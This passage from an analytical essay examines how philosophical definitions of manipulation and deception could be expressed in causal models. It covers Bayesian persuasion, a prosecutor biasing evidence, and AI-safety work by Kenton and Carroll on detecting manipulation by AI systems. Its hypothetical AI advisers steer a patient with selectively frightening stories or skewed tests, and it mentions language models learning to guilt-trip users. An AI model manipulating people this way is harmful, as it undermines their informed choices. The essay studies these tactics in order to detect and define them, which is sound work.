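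With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best choice is one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for 3/7 of innocent defendants. After such a result, the probability of guilt is

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{points to guilt}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

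This is just enough for the judge to convict. The other result proves innocence, so she acquits. The table shows the outcomes for 100 defendants and the average utility per case. The judge gets a utility of 1 for each correct verdict, and the prosecutor gets 1 for each conviction.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Judge's utility | Prosecutor's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
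| None | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Always finds the truth | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

No investigation could secure more convictions. A rational judge's probability of guilt, averaged over the investigation's possible results, must equal her starting probability of 0.3, and here it does, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. She convicts only when the probability is at least 0.5, so she can convict in at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases.

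The prosecutor's success depends on honesty. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) compares this case with one where the prosecutor can say anything without penalty. In the second case, the judge ignores him and always acquits.

The patient's commissioned adviser could use the same method if it chose which test to run. It wants her to take B, which suits her with probability 0.4, and in the original model she picks B if her belief in A is no higher than one half. The adviser's best test always favours B when B suits her, and favours B two thirds of the time when A suits her. The result therefore favours B 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 80% of the time, and is right in half of those cases. She takes B twice as often as it suits her, and her expected utility is 0.6, the same as without advice.

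### Whether a rational listener can be manipulated

The judge makes no mistakes in reasoning and knows what the prosecutor is doing. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025), which applies the idea to road traffic, treats this openness as an advantage and argues that it "precludes opportunistic deception". In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) says the dominant view among philosophers is that manipulation must bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities, but goes on to question it. On the dominant view, the judge is not manipulated.

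*Exploitative informing* argues that she is. In its version, a large farming company brings a judge one claim after another to land that belongs to small farms. The company is entitled to 30% of the land and wins 60%. Only the company can afford to gather evidence, so it alone decides what the judge can learn, and it designs every investigation to change her verdicts in its favour. The company also gets all the benefit of the new information, since its expected utility rises from 0 to 0.6 while the judge's stays at 0.7.

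The judge is no worse off than she would be with no investigation, as a classic result in decision theory implies: free evidence can never lower a rational person's expected utility. But her expected utility is 0.3 lower than it would be with an investigation that always finds the truth. If she could credibly refuse to hear anything less, the prosecutor would do better to agree, since 30 convictions are better than none. *Exploitative informing* compares the situation to a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often reject a very small share, even though it is free money.

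Under the causal definition of deception, the prosecutor oddly counts as deceiving the judge in 30 cases out of 100, those in which an innocent defendant's result points to guilt. The judge convicts, as she would if she had observed guilt, and she would have acquitted had she observed innocence. She therefore counts as believing that the defendant is guilty, which is false. The prosecutor intends the conviction but does not count as sharing that belief, because he would act the same way whatever the truth. Yet the judge knows that the chance of guilt is only one half. Inferring a yes-or-no belief from her verdict leaves out the doubt that makes her actual belief accurate.

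*Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an essay on deceptive signals, raises the same difficulty with predators that copy the mating signal of their prey. It asks whether the signal is still deceptive once the prey have adapted and it no longer moves them in the wrong direction. The judge has likewise allowed for the investigation's bias, so it seems more accurate to say that the prosecutor exploits his control over the evidence than that he deceives her. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether the word covers unfair control over what a person can learn, as well as interference with how she reasons, and the probabilities are the same either way.

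### True data and a false causal story

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows exactly how the evidence came about, but the listener in *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) must work that out. A sender chooses which variables to reveal and proposes a causal diagram to explain them. The listener sees the true statistics for every variable the sender reveals, so the sender cannot lie about the data.

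A *naive* listener accepts any diagram that fits those statistics. If two things are correlated, the sender can always persuade her that one causes the other. For example, a union might point out that its members earn more and say that membership raises wages, even if they earn more because unions tend to form in industries where wages are already high.

A *sophisticated* listener accepts a causal claim only if every diagram that fits the revealed data agrees with it. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that a sender cannot persuade her that causation runs in the reverse of its true direction, whichever variables the sender reveals. But the sender can persuade her that one thing causes another when both have a common cause.

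Suppose an MBA does nothing for earnings, and graduates earn more only because able and sociable people are more likely both to take the degree and to do well. A business school reveals three variables: degrees, earnings and job experience. Degrees and experience are unrelated in the population as a whole, but related among people with the same earnings. Among the variables she knows about, only one diagram fits this pattern:

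degree → earnings ← experience

She concludes that the degree raises earnings. Every figure is correct and her reasoning is careful, but she considers only causal diagrams made from the variables she has seen. To correct her, an employer would have to reveal every common cause. If she learns about ability but not social skills, degrees and earnings remain correlated among people of equal ability, and she still thinks one affects the other.

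A clinic could do the same to the patient by telling her truthfully that people who took A died more often, without adding that doctors gave A to the sickest patients. The deception test could catch this, since she ends up believing falsely that A causes deaths and the clinic does not believe it. But Sahbane and colleagues define propositions as statements about the values of variables, such as "the agent is strong", while "A causes deaths" is a statement about an arrow in the causal graph. To apply the test, a modeller would need to add a variable that records whether A causes deaths, and would have to know its value.

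## Philosophical definitions of manipulation and what each needs in a diagram

A modeller who adds whether treatment A causes deaths to the diagram can in principle find out the answer. Philosophers' definitions of manipulation call for other additions. One example is whether the patient notices how an adviser is influencing her, which an experiment could show. Another is how much fear of A would be appropriate. That is a question about how afraid she ought to be, which no experiment could answer.

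The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most definitions of manipulation into three families: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. It places hidden influence in the first family, but a diagram needs a separate node for it.

### Bypassing reason

If subliminal advertising worked as well as many people imagine, a message reading "Drink Coke" could make someone buy a Coke without ever entering her thoughts. This would be a clear case of manipulation, and a causal model can express it. Give the listener's conscious reasoning its own node, R, and let the message reach her choice, C, both through R and by a path that avoids it. The message bypasses her reasoning if

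$$C_{R_{silence}} \neq C_{silence}$$

The left-hand side is what she chooses if she receives the message but reasons as she would have without it. The right-hand side is what she chooses if there is no message. For the Coke buyer, the left-hand side is buying a Coke and the right-hand side is buying nothing.

We can check this condition without judging which reasons are good, but very little real influence meets it. Guilt trips, nagging, gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement) and the horror stories all work through what their targets think about. The patient hears the stories, dwells on what A might do to her and decides against it. If she had reasoned as she would have after silence, she would have picked A, so both sides of the formula are A and the condition does not count the frightening adviser as manipulative.

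A looser version of the definition counts any non-rational influence on a person's reasoning as manipulation. This covers the most alarming cases, but it also covers graphic warnings about smoking, which do not obviously manipulate anyone, and appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine how it feels to be on the receiving end. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview. One could reply that some emotional appeals are rational, but deciding which ones is close to the original question of how to separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation.

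Rational and non-rational influence may not be separable into different paths. Cohen's *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025) describes them as deeply enmeshed, often as two aspects of the same thing. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt, depending on the speaker's tone. A diagram could have one node for the words and another for the tone, but the listener's interpretation depends on both together, so neither path has a separate effect that a designer could permit or forbid.

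### Hidden influence

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This explains why people mind being manipulated even when it doesn't harm them, since they can't resist or agree to an influence they haven't noticed.

Alan Strudler's earlier formulation is almost a causal test. He thinks it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour only because she is unaware of the chain. Let K be 1 if she understands how the message is working on her and 0 if she does not. The influence depends on her ignorance if the message changes her choice when K is 0 but would not change it if we set K to 1.

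If the frightened patient calms down and goes back to A when told that her adviser picked the worst cases to put her off it, the adviser's influence depended on her ignorance. The informed patient would stay with B even after hearing that her adviser showed her the test result to change her mind. The test therefore separates the two advisers without anyone first deciding that fear is an illegitimate route. It can also separate the two clinics that share a six-node model, because the extra node gives them different functions for the patient's choice. Researchers could estimate those functions by explaining the influence to some patients and not to others.

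But the verdict depends on how much the explanation covers. The frightening adviser tells its stories only when the test favours B. If the explanation also tells the patient this, she can infer the test result, so she stays with B, now for a good reason, and the adviser passes. The adviser also passes if she understands exactly what it is doing but remains too frightened to take A.

It can also classify honest advisers as manipulative. In one of Cohen's examples, Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever her friend Michael does. Michael gives her excellent career advice in a flat voice so that she won't guess that he plans to follow it himself. Cohen thinks Michael manipulates her. Suppose a patient similarly rejects any treatment once she knows that somebody wants her to have it. The informing adviser only shows her the test result, but the adviser would count as manipulative because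 she would refuse B on learning why it had shown her the result.

Much everyday manipulation is also done openly. A parent whose teenager keeps nagging for a new phone knows what is happening, and so do most targets of guilt trips. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator hides the intention behind the influence. A diagram would then need a node for what the target believes about the manipulator's aims. But the parent knows the teenager's aim too, so this reply doesn't cover nagging.

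### Trickery

Trickery accounts treat deception as one form of manipulation. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares beliefs, desires and emotions to three levers, each with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move her levers away from these settings.

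Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by planting suspicion and inciting jealousy, largely without outright lies. Noggle gives a more ordinary example, in which Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jill is worried about losing her job. Jack reminds her of the lay-offs so he can bully her into agreeing while she is anxious. His reminder is true but irrelevant to the holidays.

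Whether an influence is manipulative depends more on the response the speaker is trying to produce than on the method. Describing starving children in vivid detail is not manipulation if the speaker wants the listener to give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. The same speech could be manipulative if the speaker thought it would make the listener care too much.

Noggle also has to say whose ideals count, and chooses those of the person doing the influencing. This keeps manipulation parallel to lying, which depends on what the speaker believes, and it lets people tell whether they are manipulating someone. To judge whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks he already is, and what Smith expects to change. For the patient, let x be her fear of A and x* the level that her adviser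 thinks appropriate. By the adviser's own estimates, message m leads her astray if

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[x \mid m] - x^*\big| > \big|\,\mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{silence}] - x^*\big|$$

Suppose the adviser thinks that A deserves a fear of 2 out of 10, which is what she already feels, and expects the stories to raise her fear to 8. If it tells the stories for that purpose, it manipulates her. If she had felt no fear and one sad story would have raised her fear to 2, telling her that story would have been counsel.

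On this version the modeller only has to find out how afraid the adviser thinks she should be, not decide how afraid she should be. But then a sincere adviser can never manipulate anyone. Noggle accepts that a racist who honestly believes his listeners should fear their neighbours does not manipulate them by stirring up that fear, and criticises him for the racism instead. It is also unclear how the formula would apply to a recommender that has no view about how anyone ought to feel. *Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan 2023) extends the trickery account to "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. That would cover influencers who ignore the ideal settings as well as those who aim away from them.

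Other trickery accounts need different inputs. Claudia Mills thinks manipulators present reasons they know are bad as good ones, so the model would need to include the manipulator's assessment of each reason. Anne Barnhill counts influence as manipulation only if the target falls short of an ideal in a way that is against the target's interests, either typically or in the present context. The frightened patient ends up with the right treatment, but an exaggerated fear of medicine usually harms people, so her adviser may still count as a manipulator. The model would therefore need data on how such fears affect other patients. Philosophers who prefer an objective standard to the influencer's own would have to put x* into the model themselves.

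Peer pressure is difficult for all these accounts. When teenagers push a friend to smoke, he may correctly believe that they will think less of him if he refuses, and nobody has tricked him. Cohen gives another example where the target's thinking seems faultless. A shrewd beggar follows a family into an expensive chocolate shop and asks the father for money in front of his children. The father gives, as his own values recommend, though he would have walked past the beggar in the street. Cohen thinks the beggar manipulates him. This is less obvious than in the smoking case, since competent fundraisers also choose a good moment to ask.

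### Pressure short of coercion

The bioethicists Faden, Beauchamp and King described a case like the smoker's, in which a patient takes a drug to avoid upsetting his doctor. On this view, a manipulator makes refusing worse for the person, but not so much worse that it amounts to coercion.

A diagram can show this with an arrow from the message to what each choice is worth to the patient. Before any advice, A is worth 0.6 to her and B is worth 0.4. Suppose the adviser makes clear that it will be cold and irritable if she picks A, a penalty that would lower A's worth to her by 0.25. A is then worth only 0.35, so she picks B, although she still thinks A is more likely to suit her. If we intervene to set the penalty to zero, she goes back to A. This account fits into a model more easily than the others because the model already includes penalties and choices.

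However, the model does not show where manipulation ends and coercion begins. The amount of pressure the target feels does not determine the boundary. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a bored rich man who offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the money harder to resist, but people ordinarily regard the threat as coercion and the offer as manipulation. The wording does not determine the boundary either, because "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you" can be a fair reminder of the consequences, an attempt to apply pressure or an outright threat, depending on the couple.

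Many manipulators apply no pressure, for example when they mention their preferred option first because people tend to choose whichever option comes first. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate people.

A manipulator can also arrange circumstances so that the target has no real choice, even though her beliefs are accurate. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the earliest papers on manipulation, imagines a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The psychiatrist realizes he is faking, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. It seems natural to say that the man has manipulated both of them, though he has deceived only the officer. In a diagram, his influence on the psychiatrist would run through her options, not her belief about whether he is ill. Mills prefers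 to reserve the word "manipulation" for influence on the target's mind.

### The surgeon's choice of words

A surgeon tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, rather than making the equivalent statement that 10% die. If a model represents the patient's belief only as a probability of survival, both statements produce a belief of 0.9, so the model predicts the same decision. The model needs another node to represent the effect of the wording, perhaps one for how prominent death is in the patient's mind. Even with that node, the definitions disagree about whether the surgeon manipulated the patient.

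| Definition | Does the surgeon manipulate her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly | No | She still thinks about the odds before deciding |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | The wording is not a reason to have the operation |
| Hidden influence | Depends | She may not notice the effect, but could perhaps work out that 10% die |
| Trickery, by the influencer's standards | Depends | The surgeon may be trying to calm an excessive fear or to hide a risk |
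| Pressure | No | Refusing costs her nothing |

The surgeon's wording is a *nudge*, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's term for a subtle influence that steers people towards better choices without coercion. Some defenders of nudges argue that deliberate framing is not manipulative because some framing is unavoidable. The surgeon has to mention survival or death, and has to put one first when mentioning both. No wording is obviously neutral, so a test that compares the patient with some baseline would be hard to apply here.

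In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse him. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who picks a wording for its effect does something different from a surgeon who picks the same wording without thinking. A model must include the surgeon's aim to represent this difference.

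Philosophers also disagree about whether nudges lead people into error. A cafeteria manager might put salad at eye level so that more customers choose it. In later work, Noggle thinks this tricks them into giving weight to something irrelevant. Cohen replies that a person with a short lunch break makes no mistake by taking the food in front of her. Noggle and Cohen could agree on every arrow and number in a causal model of the cafeteria and still disagree about whether the customers are making a mistake.

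### Looking for one definition

The simplest definition that covers both trickery and pressure joins them with "or". Rudinow did roughly this in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Such a definition gets more cases right but leaves open what trickery and pressure have in common.

In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that trickery and manipulative pressure both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery leads its victims to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Manipulative pressure leads them to do something while judging that another option would be better, which philosophers call *akrasia* or weakness of will.

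The patient's original model cannot represent her acting against her own judgment, because she always takes the treatment that looks better to her. It would need separate nodes for the option she judges best and the option she takes, with a function that allows them to differ. If the adviser's bad temper would lower the value of A by only 0.1, A is still worth 0.5 to her and B only 0.4. If she knows this and takes B anyway, she acts akratically, and on Noggle's account the adviser has manipulated her. If his bad temper would lower the value of A by 0.25, A is worth only 0.35 and B is the better choice. She then makes no mistake in taking B, so on this account she has not been manipulated.

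Cohen argues that pressure can be manipulative even when the person pressured makes no mistake. Suppose you and your partner are discussing a camping trip you do not want to go on. Your partner calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. You rightly decide that a weekend in a tent is better than disappointing them. You have made no mistake, but your partner seems to have manipulated you. In another of Cohen's cases, a friend who always agonises over decisions is about to miss the option she plainly prefers. You pester her until she shouts that she will take it, so she makes the correct choice by her own standards, but she makes it because you wore her down.

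Noggle could insist that these are cases of fair bargaining or rough kindness, not manipulation. That is more plausible for the friend than for the camping trip.

Marcia Baron instead treats manipulativeness as a vice in the influencer's character. It is a vice of excess, in Aristotle's sense, concerning how much, how and for what ends one tries to influence other people. The opposite vice is influencing people too little, as when someone withholds useful advice or lets a drunk friend drive home. Both vices matter in the patient's case, because an adviser that stays silent while she picks the wrong treatment also fails her. An objective that gives the adviser no reason to speak might prevent manipulation by encouraging this silence.

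To apply Baron's account, a model would have to represent an adviser's behaviour across many situations and include a standard for how much influence each situation calls for. Even then, it would count some behaviour as manipulation that isn't. For example, someone who keeps offering sound arguments after you have asked him to stop is trying too hard to influence you, but he is not manipulating you.

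### Doing without a definition

Given this record, some philosophers think no definition will work. Felicia Ackerman associates manipulation with a list of features that includes deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, and argues that none of them is sufficient and no single one is necessary. In Cohen's *Manipulation* (2025), it is likewise a *cluster concept*, to which different subsets of criteria can apply. Cohen adds that calling an influence manipulative means seeing the manipulator as operating the target like a mechanism. How well that metaphor fits depends on features such as:

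- whether the influencer gets into the target's head and exploits her weaknesses
- how transparent the influence is
- whether its effects on her are unwanted
- how far it departs from what people expect in that situation

The frightening adviser has several of these features. It works on the patient's fears and does not tell her that the stories are unrepresentative. But she gets the treatment she would have wanted. A model could have a node for each feature and add them up into a score, but someone would have to choose the weights, and on Cohen's view no sharp boundary separates manipulative scores from innocent ones.

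Cohen also argues that people need some practical grasp of manipulation before they can apply the proposed definitions correctly. Some definitions concern the process of influence and others the state it leaves the target in, and both kinds have counterexamples. Therapists who encourage patients to transfer childhood feelings onto them may manipulate those patients into a healthier state of mind. A couple on a bad date who fill the silence with sloppy arguments may give each other false beliefs without manipulating anyone. Somebody has to judge which consideration matters in each case, and Cohen thinks no formula replaces that judgement. If so, a modeller faces the same difficulty as a philosopher, because translating a definition into nodes and arrows does not supply that judgement.

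Others doubt that a definition is necessary. Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that makes an influence look manipulative and asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable. Sophie Gibert thinks wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some independent right, so the moral questions can be answered without defining the word. Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept, but thinks an approximate one would be enough for a legal right against some forms of manipulation.

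A designer could follow Barnhill's advice fairly directly. A clinic could discuss and test the rule "Do not make patients more afraid of a treatment than its risks warrant" without settling what manipulation is. The rule would prohibit scaring a patient with horror stories, but it would not stop an adviser from manipulating her in some other way.

### Manipulation as wrongful influence

Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, or as wrongful influence other than coercion. Allen Wood compares this with defining murder as wrongful homicide. Under such a definition, we would have to know that an influence was wrong before we could call it manipulation, so calling it manipulation could not help us decide whether it was wrong. Wood prefers to use the word for facts about a situation that can give us a reason to object to it.

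There also seem to be cases of justified manipulation. An interrogator might play on a captured terrorist's emotions to find out where a bomb is. Someone might use a guilt trip to stop a friend from returning to an abusive partner when she has already firmly decided not to return. Many philosophers would say that such manipulation is still at least somewhat objectionable, but that other considerations outweigh the objection. Cohen denies even this in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, arguing that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case.

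Labelling a node "wrongful" would be no more useful to a causal test than labelling a message "manipulative". Definitions based on awareness, faulty emotions or pressure give a modeller something to look for, even if filling in the details involves value judgements.

### What Kenton and colleagues borrowed

AI researchers have taken material from all three families. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, propose that an AI system's message is manipulative if a human registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, as a result of at least one of these causes:

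1. The message has bypassed the human's rational deliberation.
2. The human has adopted a faulty mental state.
3. The human is under pressure, because the system will impose a cost if she does not do what it says.

Kenton and colleagues took the idea of a faulty mental state from Noggle's 1996 paper and joined the causes with "or", as Rudinow had done. The benefit condition is less common in philosophy because it is often unclear what benefits a human manipulator. An AI system usually has a known training objective, so its designers can check whether the human's response raises its reward. Kenton and colleagues want this condition to separate manipulation that the objective encourages from mere error. They don't require intent to manipulate.

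The benefit condition is close to the instrumental control incentive, and both of the patient's advisers meet it. The adviser who frightens her also meets one of the three further conditions, because her exaggerated fear is a faulty mental state. The adviser who informs her meets none of the three. The definition therefore gives the expected answer, but only because someone has judged her fear excessive.

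The benefit condition excludes some cases that look manipulative. For example, a language model might learn to guilt-trip users by imitating novels, even if users' responses never affected its reward in training. This definition would count its guilt trips as errors rather than manipulation.

In other respects the definition is very broad, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. It can cover the smoking pictures, a story that plays on the reader's emotions, and a joke that makes the listener briefly believe something false. They would still rather know about all such behaviour, even when it helps people. This is reasonable for a monitoring system whose alerts a person will review, but using the definition as a training rule could teach a model to avoid harmless devices such as plot twists.

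They suggest penalising manipulation by learning from human preferences, but point out that the people who judge the system must not themselves be manipulated. One remedy might be to have someone outside the conversation judge it. That person would also judge the patient's fear, which the diagram does not settle.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions vary: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it is harmful. They do not offer another definition of their own.

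A causal influence diagram captures the incentive axis through the path criterion, but intent requires more information. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. Without the intent axis, a definition might count accidents, such as when a system trying out random actions happens to do something covert, harmful and well rewarded. Carroll and colleagues are reluctant to call this manipulation, and the causal definitions of intention can exclude it. Those definitions require a utility function and beliefs, which may be hard to find inside a language model but are still facts about the system.

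Baron thinks someone can manipulate without intending to, by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how they do it. An algorithm that tests thousands of notifications and keeps those that bring users back might fit this description, though it is hard to say what recklessness means for an algorithm. Its designers could certainly have been reckless if they released it without checking which notifications it kept.

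Covertness is partly an empirical matter. Carroll and colleagues define it as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her, so a model can include it as a node. It is harder to measure, because people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, but somebody would still have to decide what people need to understand.

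Carroll and colleagues argue that manipulation probably has to be covert, because a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. Nagging fits this scheme badly. The teenager's parent knows about the nagging and has not agreed to it, but few people would say the parent had no choice but to buy the phone.

Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. A structural model can compute that comparison once somebody has supplied a measure of well-being and said what would have happened instead. Carroll and colleagues regard both choices as value-laden, and expect disputes over harmful changes in belief or preference to be politically fraught. They also interpret the three causes in Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation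 as kinds of harm, so a faulty mental state can count as harm even if the person is better off overall.

When B suits the patient, her utility is 1 after the horror stories and would have been 0 after silence, so by Richens and colleagues' definition the stories do not harm her. If being frightened lowers her utility by 0.2, she ends up at 0.8, which is still much better than after silence but worse than the 1 she would have had if the adviser had shown her the test result. Whether the adviser harmed her then depends on which comparison is right and on how much utility somebody decides to subtract for her fear.

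## Whether the principal's response depends on good reasons

How to score the patient's fear matters less if the problem is how she came to choose B. Suppose A had been right for her. She would have picked A if the adviser had shown her the test result, but she would still have picked B if the adviser had told her the same stories. Several philosophers define manipulation by this kind of insensitivity to reasons, and their definitions give causal models the best chance of separating legitimate persuasion from manipulation.

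### Influence that fails to track reasons

As Gorin points out, manipulation often works through its target's reasoning instead of bypassing it. Gorin's own proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". Gorin's chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022) spells this out. A person who deliberately gets someone to do something, without coercing her, manipulates her if at least one of these is true:

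1. He thinks she lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. He thinks she has sufficient reason, but that is not why he wants her to do it.
3. Her good reason is why he wants her to do it, but he gets her to do it for a different reason.
4. He uses a method that does not reliably track reasons.

If you truthfully tell a friend that she will love a concert, but only because you want a lift there, you meet condition 2. The frightening adviser wants the patient to take B because B suits her, but she takes B out of an exaggerated fear of A, so the adviser meets condition 3. It also meets condition 4, since its stories would work just as well if A were right for her. The informing adviser meets none of these conditions.

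On Massimo Renzo's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a manipulator exploits the target's ability to act on reasons to make her respond to them badly. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or she may do it for the wrong reason. This explains how an adviser can manipulate the patient into the best available result. Renzo adds that even a well-meaning manipulator imposes an end on the target instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue her own.

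Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, looks instead at why the influencer chose the method, and describes manipulation as careless influence. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, prefers the word "indifferent", because manipulators often plan with great care. They use a method because it works, and don't care whether it reveals reasons to the target. This account can apply to software without intentions, such as a recommender whose function is to hold people's attention and not to show them reasons for watching, buying or believing anything.

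Klenk suggests checking for signs of indifference by comparing what a system said to a user with what it would have said to that user if its aim had been to reveal reasons. An adviser with that aim would have shown the patient her test result, which the informing adviser did and the frightening adviser did not.

Klenk's definition is less favorable to the informing adviser than this comparison is. Suppose a company trains an adviser only on whether patients end up with the right treatment. Both messages earn the adviser the same reward, so if it shows the patient the result, it does so because that works. Under Klenk's definition, telling her the truth for that reason is manipulation. Klenk acknowledges the risk that all generative AI would count as manipulative, which would make the definition useless for telling good systems from bad ones.

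### Reasons-responsiveness

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out what it means to respond to reasons as part of a theory of when people are morally responsible for their actions. They ask whether the process that led to an action, which they call its mechanism, responds to reasons. To test this, we keep the mechanism the same, imagine that the person had good reason to act differently, and ask what she would have done.

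Fischer and Ravizza separate recognising reasons, or *receptivity*, from acting on them, or *reactivity*. For someone to be responsible, they require an understandable pattern of recognising reasons and the ability to act on at least some of them. Someone who would refuse an operation with a 30% risk of death but accept the same operation with a 40% risk lacks such a pattern, because they respond to the risk in some sense, but nobody could understand that response as weighing it. Fischer and Ravizza don't require people to act on every sufficient reason, because weak-willed people are still responsible for what they do.

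Their procedure resembles an intervention on a structural model. The mechanism corresponds to the functions that produce a person's choice, and the reasons to variables we can set to new values.

### A counterfactual test

The following test combines Gorin's idea of tracking reasons with Fischer and Ravizza's procedure, though none of these philosophers offers it. Suppose B suits the patient, and an adviser gets her to choose it. The test is whether she would still choose B if A suited her instead and the adviser still aimed to get her to choose B.

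The model needs two new nodes with arrows into the message. G is the treatment that the adviser wants her to choose, and K is the tactic it uses. If K is "show the result", the message is whatever the test result says. If K is "tell the stories", the message is the same stories every time. With S as the true state and C as her choice, we calculate

$$C_{S=A,\;G=B,\;K=k}$$

which is what she would choose if A suited her while the adviser still wanted her to take B and still used tactic k. The tactic fails the test if the answer is B.

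| Tactic | Her choice when B suits her | Her choice if A suited her | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the test result | B | A | Passes |
| Tell the stories | B | B | Fails |

The verdicts depend on what we keep the same when we suppose that A suited the informed patient. If we kept the actual message, she would see a result in favour of B and wrongly pick B, so both advisers would fail. If we kept each adviser's original policy, both would stay silent and she would pick A, so both would pass. We can separate the two advisers only if we keep each one's aim and tactic and let these determine what the message says.

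Fear that rises and falls with the real danger would pass this test, which works without anyone declaring fear an illegitimate means of persuasion. The test also catches manipulation by an adviser who means well and achieves the best result, which tests based on harm miss, and it can apply to tactics that aren't on any list. A clinic could run it as an experiment by giving volunteers imaginary cases in which A is the right treatment and seeing which tactics still lead them to B.

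The relabelling argument still applies, though. In the version with two clinics, a computer releases the stories only when the laboratory test favours B. If A suited the patient, the second adviser could not tell her the stories, she would pick A, and the adviser would pass. To fail the adviser, a modeller would have to imagine that the computer's lock is broken but the laboratory test is still accurate. This is somewhat justified, because the patient relies on the test's accuracy in deciding and knows nothing about the lock. But the modeller has then decided which of two equally reliable links belongs to her reasons.

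### Degrees of dependence

Most evidence is less decisive than the patient's test result, so a more general version measures how much the facts change the probability of her choice:

$$P(C=B \mid do(S=B),\,k) - P(C=B \mid do(S=A),\,k)$$

Showing her the accurate result scores 1 − 0 = 1, and telling her the stories scores 1 − 1 = 0. The commissioned adviser designs its own test, which always favours B when B suits her and favours B two thirds of the time when A suits her, so it scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

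A well-meaning doctor whose only available test was equally unreliable would also score 1/3, because the score measures how closely the principal's choice follows the facts, not whether somebody weakened the evidence on purpose. An adviser who never speaks scores 0, because the principal then picks A whatever the facts are. A low score is therefore evidence of manipulation only if the adviser influenced the principal.

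The result of the test can also depend on how far the facts are changed. Suppose a surgeon's patient will agree to an operation with a survival rate above 80% if the surgeon talks about survival, but insists on more than 95% if the surgeon talks about deaths. The true rate is 90%, so her decision depends on the wording. If the rate were 50%, she would refuse with either wording, so talking about survival would seem to pass the test. If the rate were 85% and the surgeon talked about survival, she would still agree, even if on calm reflection she would want at least 88%. Testing a range of rates, as Fischer and Ravizza's pattern requires, would reveal this insensitivity, but only to someone who knew the lowest rate she would accept on reflection.

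### Taking an expert's word

Patients often follow a doctor's advice without seeing the evidence. Klenk points out that people accept much testimony at face value once they judge its source credible, and that this is unlikely to be manipulation.

The counterfactual test would wrongly fail almost all expert advice. Suppose an honest doctor tells the patient that B suits her, and she believes it. If A suited her instead but the aim were still to get her to take B, a determined adviser would say the same thing, and she would still take B.

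The doctor's honesty protects the patient, so the model needs to hold it fixed too. If the test favoured A, an honest doctor would not tell the patient that B suits her, however much the doctor wanted her to take B. The patient would then choose A, so the doctor passes. The frightening adviser still fails, because its stories are true and so a rule against false statements would not stop it from telling them. A rule against misleading selection would stop it, but a designer can't write that rule without already knowing which selections mislead.

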